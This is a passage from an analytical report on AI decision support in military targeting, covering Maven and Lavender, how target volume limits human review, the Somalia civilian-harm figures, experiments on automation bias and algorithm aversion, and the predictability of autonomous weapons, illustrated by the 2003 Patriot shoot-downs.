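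The Pentagon has since replaced Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Neither users' preferences nor a smooth changeover shows whether the advice got better or worse. Any lessons about Claude's mistakes in this work may not apply to its successors, so a force that changes models has to test again.

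### How much review the volume allows

Maven's supporters mostly measure its benefits in speed. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. An anonymous official told Manson that language models added a further fivefold gain. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. None of these figures measures rigour, although CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of it.

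Many of the 2,000 people were presumably moving data, not examining targets. If Cukor's 3 per cent applied to them, they did as much analysis as about 60 people working full-time, still three times as many as 20. His figure was an offhand estimate about a different group, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it shows how a cell can maintain its output and give every analyst better tools while putting less human attention into each target.

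A hypothetical example shows the effect of volume. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 10 per cent are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors, 50 wrong targets pass. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each have 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 minutes per nomination.

With 5,000 nominations, they have under 3 minutes for each. If they still catch half of the errors, 250 wrong targets pass. They will probably catch fewer, because looking at new imagery or calling another agency takes longer than 3 minutes. If they catch only a fifth, 400 pass, which is eight times as many as before, although the number of nominations has grown only fivefold.

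More accurate software does not necessarily solve this. If an upgrade halves the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent but raises nominations from 1,000 to 5,000, wrong nominations rise from 100 to 250. More civilians can then be in danger, even though the maker can truthfully advertise the system as twice as reliable.

Abraham's sources described spending 20 seconds on each name. At that rate, the same twenty people could approve all 37,000 names on Lavender's reported list in little more than ten hours. In 20 seconds, a reviewer can check that a voice is male but can hardly test whether the name belongs on the list.

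Dividing minutes by targets would be misleading for the opening day in Iran, because staff had prepared those strikes in advance. The relevant measure is how long someone examined each target before approving it, including on earlier days, and the Pentagon has not published that. Review time also helps only if reviewers can consult evidence that the software did not use. Otherwise they may spend 14 minutes rereading the same material that caused the model's error. Experiments can test whether people defer to such advice when they do have time.

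A force could instead decide first how long each review should take. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, twenty people can complete 960 in a shift, and the other 4,040 nominations have to wait. Commanders would lose some targets, mostly mobile ones, so they might reasonably set a shorter check for a tank in open desert than for a house in a town.

### Civilian harm and the Somalia figures

Such software could plausibly protect civilians by searching more footage for people near a target, comparing a location with maps and no-strike lists, and giving analysts more time to think. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, argues from Israel's experience that AI can help commanders take in information from various sources in real time. The Israeli military told the Washington Post in December 2024 that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made human decisions more accurate. Palantir makes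 a similar claim about Maven. Neither has published the strike data needed to check these claims.

Shabibi's analysis, which Airwars and The Intercept published jointly in November 2026, is a rare attempt to test the claim with casualty records. Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, and Airwars compared the two years before with the two years after, counting strikes it attributes to US forces. Bot Mutiny gives the figures.

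| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The actual rate was 0.52, which accounts for the other 19 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed anyone also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to more than 30 of 153, but with numbers this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

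Any of three other changes made at about the same time could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the near-certainty standard for strikes there. His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role this way is nearly impossible.

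The analysis is therefore weak evidence that Maven caused the deaths, but better evidence against a confident claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer. A large improvement should have shown up in the rate of harm, unless the looser rules cancelled it out. The analysis also concerns Maven's earliest models. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that the risks of getting things wrong there, meaning risks to the operation, were not as high. We can learn little about Maven in 2026 from how its 2017 software performed in those conditions. The Pentagon could determine far better how Maven affects the rate of harm by recording, for each strike, what the software contributed and what investigators later found.

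### More targets and less restraint

Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, two Israeli legal scholars, worry that AI could increase destruction even when it identifies targets correctly. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises their argument. The law of armed conflict never requires an army to attack every lawful target, and armies have usually left many alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they could not find them all. When software can find them, that last reason no longer applies, and armies move closer to causing as much destruction as the law allows.

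Shereshevsky gives the example of a human staff that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and a system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If each attack is expected to kill one civilian, and this is not excessive for any of them, attacking every target would raise the expected civilian deaths from 100 to 18,250 a year without any unlawful strikes. Proportionality does not prevent this, because commanders apply it to one attack at a time and nobody has to add up the deaths.

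The rule may be more restrictive than the argument implies. Killing the ten-thousandth junior fighter probably brings much less military advantage than killing the first hundred commanders, so the civilian harm it can justify should shrink as the list grows. But this requires staff to reassess the advantage during the campaign, and a fixed limit on civilian harm for every junior militant, like the one Abraham's sources described, would prevent that reassessment.

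However, commanders may set the pace rather than software. An army can use a faster system to check the same number of targets more thoroughly, and armies have destroyed whole cities without computers. The evidence from Gaza partly supports this. According to the New York Times, Israeli commanders decided to loosen their rules on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack. In Iran, the daily number of targets fell from more than 1,000 on the first day to an average of about 320 over the next 37 days. The software had not become slower, so orders, aircraft, munitions or the supply of worthwhile targets must have set the limit.

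But commanders can only choose a pace that is possible. Abraham's sources described superiors who kept demanding more targets, and a staff that could find only 50 a year would have had to refuse. In that account, software let staff meet a demand that it had not created. Shereshevsky accepts that the size of the effect is unknown, and that states in a bitter urban war might cause nearly as much destruction even if limited to human capacity. The effect is likely to be largest where commanders already want to strike as much as they can, and small where ammunition or political caution limits them.

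As a remedy, Shereshevsky suggests a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that use decision support. The law could presume such strikes illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or permit them only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that "high value" is hard to define and that the rule might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. It would also be hard to tell which strikes the rule covered. By early 2026 every American combatant command had licences for Maven, so almost any strike could count as assisted. A force that wanted to avoid the rule would also have a reason not to record what the software contributed.

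## Experiments on whether people trust machine advice too much or too little

Extra review time protects civilians only if reviewers use it to reject bad advice. Many lawyers and ethicists doubt that they will, because they expect automation bias, the tendency to rely on machine advice more than its accuracy warrants. Shereshevsky objects that these writers rarely offer evidence from targeting and tend to overlook algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject machine advice that is better than one's own judgement. A reviewer with automation bias might approve a strike on a college that the software has labelled a barracks. Disregarding the machine can also be deadly, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that their combat system had recorded correctly.

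### How to recognise misplaced trust

In an invented example, an officer identifies 80 per cent of vehicles correctly, the software identifies 90 per cent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 vehicles, they will disagree about 26. The software will be right about 18 of those and the officer about 8. An officer who always accepts the software's answer gets 90 vehicles right, compared with 80 for one who never does. An officer who always knew when to accept it would get 98.

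The officer who always defers follows wrong advice eight times. A researcher who counted only those eight cases would report automation bias, even though deferring is the better policy unless the officer can tell good advice from bad. A fair test must therefore also count the good advice that participants reject, and consider what they could have known about the adviser.

Some experiments test whether people respond differently to the same advice when it comes from a machine rather than a person. They can reveal a preference for one source, but not whether people trust either source too much or too little.

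### Following wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*).

Both groups had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They practised five times and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. After answering, participants usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and the researchers described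 each source as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against what they saw, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 per cent. Civilians did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 per cent. These percentages are low partly because the AI was right in about half of the trials, when nobody could follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on the wrong-advice trials alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. It gives roughly double the rates, at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

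Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI made the cadets more discerning. They may be right, but the regression does not support the claim about familiarity, since people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered a request from the director of their course. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing will do no worse on average by taking advice of unknown quality, so some of the civilians' errors may not have involved excessive trust.

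The cadets switched after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from an adviser described as well tested and 4.6 per cent from one described as still in testing, whereas the civilians barely distinguished between the two. A commander would want officers to make that distinction, but it brought no benefit here because the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description.

In their full sample, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this to beginners in many fields, who tend to overrate what they know. But a switch could be from a wrong answer to a right one, so these figures don't measure how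 often the advice misled people.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more alarming result. The researchers ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then returned without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer, and finally chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it was fallible.

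When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72 per cent before the advice to 54 per cent after a disagreement. Online, it fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Making the robot look human had little effect. Participants still changed their answer in 65 per cent of disagreements when a machine displayed its verdict in a text box.

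The robot's agreement also misled people. Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed with it became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although they had learned nothing, because the robot agreed half the time whether or not they were right. An officer who treats software's agreement as independent confirmation without knowing how accurate the software is would make the same mistake, and counting changed decisions would not reveal it.

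The gap between these results and the West Point ones is smaller than it looks, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures cover all the easier trials with AI advice. Out of every 100 disagreements in the laboratory, participants switched about 58 times and ended up with about 18 fewer right answers, so about 38 switches were from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Disagreements made up half of the trials, so participants switched to wrong advice in about 19 per cent of all laboratory trials. The same calculation gives about 23 per cent online. These rough estimates assume that participants were as accurate as usual before the robot disagreed. They suggest that participants in the robot experiments followed wrong advice a little more than twice as often as Kahn's civilians and five or six times as often as the cadets.

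### Rejecting good advice

Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good AI advice than to accept bad advice. Their scoring makes this comparison less secure. They counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so a cadet who correctly called an aircraft hostile, heard the AI agree and kept the answer seems to count as having rejected the AI.

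The totals support this reading. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, must have involved correct advice, and the reported 229 cases of aversion would be 89 per cent of those. Cadets who had got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right can hardly have disagreed with correct advice that often. In most of the 229 cases, the cadet had probably already given the right answer.

If three-quarters of the cadets' first answers were right, about 64 of the 258 were wrong, and cadets corrected 29 of those after hearing the AI. They would then have rejected useful advice about 55 per cent of the time. If half of the civilians' first answers were right, the same calculation gives about 80 per cent for them. These figures are rough because the test rounds were harder than the practice. But they show that the two groups could have differed greatly in how well they used good advice, even though their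 rates of "aversion" were nearly identical.

Someone who keeps a wrong answer may be confident in what they saw rather than distrustful of the machine, and might have ignored a human colleague too. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their comparison suggests that it matters, because cadets switched after 6.5 per cent of AI recommendations and 6.1 per cent of human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

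Better evidence of a preference for human advice comes from Israel. In the project description *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler asked whether military personnel would defer to AI because it seems objective or prefer people because of AI's limitations. They built a replica of a real targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They published the results as *Black Box Warfare* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026.

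Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software. This preference was especially strong when the strike would cause high collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky reports no sign of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

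This is the largest of the military experiments, and its participants belonged to a force that uses such software. But it measured how willing they were to approve strikes, not whether their decisions were right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 40 per cent of the targets are lawful, and that participants approve 60 per cent of strikes when a human analyst recommends them and 50 per cent when the software does. Both groups would be too trusting, but comparing them would show only that people prefer human advice. If the software were more accurate than the analysts, that preference would be a serious mistake. The result does count against the idea that officers approve strikes more readily because a computer recommended them.

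A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), who had read the paper, reported that reviewers approved more strikes if they were male, were politically conservative or felt vengeful towards the enemy. A commander's choice of who reviews the software's recommendations may therefore affect the outcome as much as the design of the screen.

### Ignoring labels on a video

Australian researchers found that advice can also have no measurable effect. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets film of a stranger approaching or passing friendly troops. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, controlled a crosshair with a mouse, and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those that object-recognition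 software produces, and the labels were wrong in some of these clips.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues had told the cadets that labels could be wrong, which they suggest may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. Their other explanation is that people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar technology. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army paper on experiments of this kind, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which operators feel sure of what they see.

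That confidence was often misplaced. In the clips where someone came out of a cabin, cadets made far more mistakes when the person carried a camera than a rifle. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, which converts a score into a probability, they imply that cadets viewing the sharper footage decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time for the rifle and only 29 per cent for the camera. The only possible mistake with a camera was to shoot, so a correct label could have prevented many wrong shots, but the cadets apparently didn't use it.

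The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Correct labels could have raised or lowered the odds of a right decision in the same clips by about half without the researchers detecting it. The finding still counts somewhat against the expectation that displaying labels is enough to save civilians.

### Advice about moral choices

Reviewers also have to judge whether expected civilian harm is acceptable, and the software may recommend an answer to that question that nobody can check against the facts. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a simulated command centre. They then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers to the reverse. Saving the soldiers led to fewer deaths in total.

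After their assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The proportion was almost the same for the robot assistant (20 of 41) and the human assistant (10 of 21). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the 30 who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

These cadets may have found both arguments reasonable, or they may have thought that the researchers wanted them to respond. Tossell and colleagues did not ask a comparison group to reconsider without advice, so the study can't separate these explanations. It does suggest that the order in which an adviser raises considerations can affect a decision about many lives, even when the adviser is a robot no more persuasive than a person. If software always presents the military advantage first and mentions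 the civilians later, or not at all, officers may never change their decision a second time.

A machine can also influence people towards caution. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes an experiment in which cadets played drone operators and weighed the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an "aggressive" AI and with a "conservative" one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. Feeling less responsible could, but need not, make someone check less carefully.

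### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | How they could check the advice | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Compare the visible features of the aircraft with a guide | Switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% and 9.0% of easier trials |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 people in two experiments | Try to remember a picture they had glimpsed | Changed their answer in 58% and 67% of disagreements |
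| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Read the supporting intelligence, in more detail in some cases | Preferred human analysts until they had more detail |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 cadets | Watch the person on the video | No detectable effect of labels |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | None, as the question had no agreed answer | About half changed their choice |

People seem to defer to machine advice mostly when they have little evidence of their own. In the robot experiments, participants who kept their answers had started out about 66 per cent confident, and those who changed them about 50 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn likewise found that participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. If this pattern holds in targeting, an analyst may overrule the software too readily when looking at a tank in open desert, and accept its output too readily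 when judging whether a man in a city belongs to an armed group, where mistakes are most dangerous to civilians.

Feedback helps people judge both themselves and the adviser. In the aircraft experiments, participants received feedback during practice, and those who did better in practice were slightly less likely to switch later. Participants in the robot experiments never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they had no evidence that the robot was better at the task, but they rated it well above themselves.

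The participants' only clue to the robot's accuracy was how often it disagreed with them. If a person is right 72 per cent of the time and an adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, they should disagree in about 32 per cent of trials. An adviser who guesses will disagree in 50 per cent. Twelve trials are too few to tell the two advisers apart, because even the good one would disagree at least six times in about one run out of six. The difference would be much clearer over several hundred decisions, so a force could use the rate of disagreement as a warning before anyone knows what the targets really were, though a high rate could be the fault of either the people or the software.

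People can also trust machines too little. Dobos and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people wrongly avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. A reviewer who catches one absurd recommendation may later ignore a good one.

Time pressure seems a weak explanation for the differences. People had only seconds to identify the aircraft, yet they rarely switched to wrong advice. In the robot experiments, people could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, but they switched to wrong advice far more often. The extra time did not help them because the picture no longer contained the symbol they needed.

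Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might use flawed advice better if they had to deliberate for a set period before receiving it or saw it only on request. They cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which interventions that made people think more analytically reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. Making people commit to an answer first is not enough. Participants in both the robot and the aircraft experiments did so, but those in the robot experiments still deferred to the robot in most disagreements, while those in the aircraft experiments mostly kept their own answers. Committing first records what the person thought without help, but it probably protects judgement only when the person can return to the evidence behind that answer.

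*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people worked with a biased AI and then continued without it. In one experiment, they kept making the AI's kind of error at the same rate and extended it to ambiguous cases. An analyst who has used the same system for months may therefore repeat its errors even in a first answer that is meant to be independent.

The effect of high stakes depends on what the machine recommends. The Israeli participants were especially reluctant to rely on software when many civilians might die. In the robot experiments, people were less willing to abandon a judgement that the target was a civilian than one that it was an enemy. Both groups seem to have wanted more assurance before killing. This caution was limited, because a majority still changed their minds when the robot disagreed, and no real lives were at stake in either study.

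Finally, the studies made different comparisons. The Israeli study found that people preferred human advice to machine advice, while the robot experiments compared people's decisions before and after random advice and found that they gave way too easily. Both findings could apply to the same officer, who might trust software less than a colleague but still more than is justified.

### Whether explanations improve accuracy

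The Israeli result has encouraged the idea that software should give reasons for its recommendations. According to the reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the second experiment added three items of source data to each scenario. The researchers report that such features reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But a smaller gap between how officers responded to human and machine advice doesn't show whether they approved fewer bad strikes.

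An approval rate alone does not show whether explanations help officers reject wrong recommendations. In a hypothetical case, software makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, officers approve 48 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. With one style of explanation, they approve 64 right and 16 wrong. With another, they approve 72 right and 8 wrong. Both styles raise total approvals from 60 to 80, but the first leads to more wrong strikes and the second to fewer. Researchers can detect this difference only if they know which recommendations are wrong.

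An explanation is more likely to improve accuracy if it helps the reader find a mistake. "Military facility, listed in the target database, next to a naval base" would have accurately explained why software might recommend the school at Minab, but it would probably have reassured a reviewer. "The latest image is seven years old, and nobody has checked who uses the building" would have given the reviewer something to check. Both statements explain the recommendation, so "explainable AI" is too loose a requirement to put in a contract.

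Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti with similar findings. Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. An officer with three minutes to spend on a target may learn little from a long technical explanation and come away with only the impression that someone has already checked the target.

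Clive Robinson raised another limit of explanations in a comment on Schneier on Security. An analyst who sees the inputs displayed can't tell whether the system has left others out. Three items of source data may all support a strike because the software selected only supporting items. A fairer display would include the strongest evidence against the recommendation, and a useful experiment would compare displays with and without that evidence on cases with known answers.

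### What the experiments leave out

In most of these studies, people made ten or twelve decisions in one sitting. Even the cadets who spent three months with an assistant answered only one dilemma. None of the experiments tested people at the end of a night shift or on their two-hundredth target of the day. The experiments also used advisers that were wrong much more often than a military force would hope its software would be. The aircraft advice was right or wrong at random, and the robot's verdicts had no connection to the correct answers.

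Rare errors may be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is because a reviewer who has checked 300 good recommendations in a row has learned that checking seems unnecessary. Better software could therefore make fewer errors in total while reviewers miss a larger share of them.

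Participants in the experiments had no commander demanding more targets, and they could reject advice without harming their careers or delaying an operation. Kahn and colleagues point out that officers might be under standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the organisation is at fault, whatever the officers' psychology. They also think that early reports of Lavender's operators approving targets within seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. If commanders did set those levels, an officer who was sceptical of the software could still have approved its recommendations.

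The aircraft experiments could not measure failures to act when the machine gives no prompt, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. In targeting, such failures may matter as much as following wrong advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software checks 1,000 targets for civilians nearby, that 100 have some, and that it flags 90 of them. A reviewer who carefully examines every flagged target, but no others, will miss the remaining ten. Those ten look the same as the 900 clear targets, so a reviewer who checked the unflagged targets would find civilians near only one in 91. Most people would probably stop checking long before they found the first few, and an experiment with ten trials is too short to show when.

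## Autonomous weapons and judgement exercised before launch

An autonomous weapon can attack a target without anyone looking at it first, whereas a person reviewing software recommendations has a particular target to examine. The commander approves a target profile, an area, a duration and conditions of use (such as daylight only, or no more than three attacks), and the weapon attacks whatever matches the profile within those limits. The commander therefore has to predict what the weapon will encounter rather than recognise a target.

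In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC (2026) counts even ordinary landmines as autonomous weapons, since a mine explodes under anyone heavy enough to set it off. Other examples are the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles, similar systems on tanks, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until their sensors find something to attack. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and with a supervisor who could stop them. The ICRC worries that forces are moving away from these practices, towards swarms and a wider range of targets.

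### What the commander knows at launch

In a hypothetical extension of the warehouse case, the armed group has mounted its rocket launchers on lorries. The commander can send a drone that searches for and attacks them by itself, or one whose operator watches a lorry and decides whether to attack it.

| Question | Commander launching the autonomous drone | Operator watching a lorry |
|---|---|---|
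| What will the missile hit? | Anything that matches the profile | This lorry |
| Where and when? | Somewhere in 100 square kilometres, in the next six hours | At this bend in the road, now |
| Who is nearby? | An estimate for the whole area | Whoever the camera can see |
| What if the situation changes? | Only changes foreseen before launch count | The operator can still hold fire |

The operator's advantage is easy to exaggerate, since the crew at Uruzgan watched for hours and still misjudged who was in the vehicles. But during that time, the report of a child could have changed the decision. After an autonomous weapon is launched, new evidence helps only if someone who can recall the weapon receives it.

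Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, and whether several strikes by one weapon are one attack or many. In the ICRC's view, each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the commander must be satisfied before activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time before it switches off.

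That test is demanding for proportionality because the commander doesn't yet know which lorry the weapon will hit or who will be standing beside it. An average for the area is not enough if some of the possible strikes would be excessive. The ICRC accepts that connected strikes can share a military advantage. For example, a force that sends several loitering munitions against the radars of one air-defence system may judge each strike by what it contributes to the whole attack. If the strikes are unconnected, the commander has to justify each one separately.

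Prediction is easier when the target's legal status is stable. A tank or a military radar is a military objective by nature. A warehouse is one only while it holds rockets, and its shape and temperature may not change after the rockets are removed. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon triggered by the sound and shape of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to set off. It contrasts this with a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed, which fleeing civilians may also be driving.

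Even for tanks and armoured vehicles, the profile omits relevant facts. Some armies use armoured carriers as ambulances, and a heat sensor can't detect a red cross. A tank crew may be trying to surrender, or may have parked beside an occupied house.

### Area, time and look-alikes

Suppose the commander's drone carries several small missiles, and its profile is a lorry of a certain length with a raised metal frame and a warm engine. Crane lorries and lorries carrying pipes look much the same to its sensors. The planners expect it to meet 100 of these civilian look-alikes, and tests suggest that it wrongly attacks 1 per cent of them. All these numbers are invented. If e is the error rate and n the number of look-alikes, then

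chance of at least one wrong attack = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose a weapon has a 1 per cent chance of attacking each civilian lorry it encounters. If it encounters 100 during a mission and its errors are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one is 63 per cent.

If the commander halves the area so that the drone meets 50 look-alikes, the chance of at least one wrong attack falls from 63 to 39 per cent. The average number of wrong attacks falls by half, from 1 to 0.5, but the chance falls by less because the 63 per cent includes missions with two or more wrong attacks. To bring the chance below 5 per cent, the commander would have to ensure that the drone met no more than five look-alikes.

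Halving the area may also halve the number of real launchers the drone finds. But if intelligence shows that the group fires from one valley, the commander can exclude the rest of the district and miss few launchers. Where traffic keeps arriving, a shorter mission exposes fewer vehicles to the drone. Choosing a better hour also helps, since most crane lorries have cold engines at three in the morning. In each case the commander uses knowledge of local life to reduce the danger, without changing the weapon's accuracy.

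The formula treats each encounter as independent, but a machine's errors often occur together. A drone might judge perfectly on 99 missions out of 100, then mistake every crane lorry for a launcher on the hundredth, in freezing fog. Its average error rate is still 1 per cent. The chance of any wrong attack is only 1 per cent per mission, but when one happens the drone may fire every missile it has at civilians. On such a mission, a smaller area does little to limit the harm, but a rule that the drone must stop after one attack until someone has looked at the result limits it greatly.

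### Why a tested error rate may not hold

The figure of 1 per cent has to be estimated from trials, and small trials give a false sense of safety. If testers show the weapon 100 look-alikes and it attacks none, the true error rate could still be almost 3 per cent. At that rate, a mission with 100 look-alikes would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one wrong attack. Testers would need about 300 trials without an error to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. They would need about 5,800 to support a claim that a mission with 100 look-alikes has less than a 5 per cent chance of a wrong attack.

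Those trials also have to resemble the battlefield. In snow, Maven's early accuracy on tanks fell below 30 per cent. Suppose the drone's error rate is 1 per cent in clear weather and 5 per cent in rain, and that it meets 20 of its 100 look-alikes in rain. The chance of at least one wrong attack is then 84 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the weather is clear throughout.

Unlike the weather, an enemy can adapt to the weapon. An enemy who learns the target profile can cover the launchers' metal frames with tarpaulins so that the drone misses them, or build decoys from scrap pipe so that it wastes its missiles. The enemy could also move the launchers into a district full of crane lorries. The weapon's error rate per object would stay the same, but the number of objects it assesses (n) would rise. The ICRC also cites hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons,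 and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime tests.

Software that keeps learning after launch raises a further problem, because the weapon in the field is no longer the one that testers examined. The ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so already unlawful. More generally, it regards a commander who cannot understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects as firing blind. It wants users to understand fairly practical things: what the sensors measure, what the target profile includes, how darkness or weather affects performance, and how the weapon responds to deception. A commander could know all of this without being able to trace a calculation through a neural network, although a literal reading of "explain" might rule out most modern machine learning.

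### The Patriot shoot-downs

Supervision is the usual answer to these worries. Two accidents in Iraq in 2003 suggest how little a supervisor may be able to do.

On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The target profile for that class was too broad because it covered missiles in service around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

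The crew could have refused to fire, but they had almost nothing to base that decision on except the label and track the machine gave the target. They had about a minute to decide and believed that the missile was heading for them. The Tornado's identification transponder, which had probably failed, did not respond. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery.

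On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes what happened in his book *Army of None* (2018). Soldiers had been keeping their launchers on standby to prevent accidents. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, they were ordered to make the launchers ready. The system was still set to fire automatically, and it fired. By this account, the soldiers had thought they would still decide whether to fire once the launchers were ready.

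The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of opportunities to misread a friendly aircraft. With a million opportunities and an error rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one error is 63 per cent.

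In the lorry example, a supervisor who stopped half of the drone's wrong attacks would cut the 63 per cent to 39, as much as halving the area does. Supervisors need time and a second source of information to do this, and one who saw only the word "launcher" on a screen would hardly change the figure. The first Patriot crew had an incorrect label and little means of checking it, unlike the men on the Vincennes, whose data were correct.

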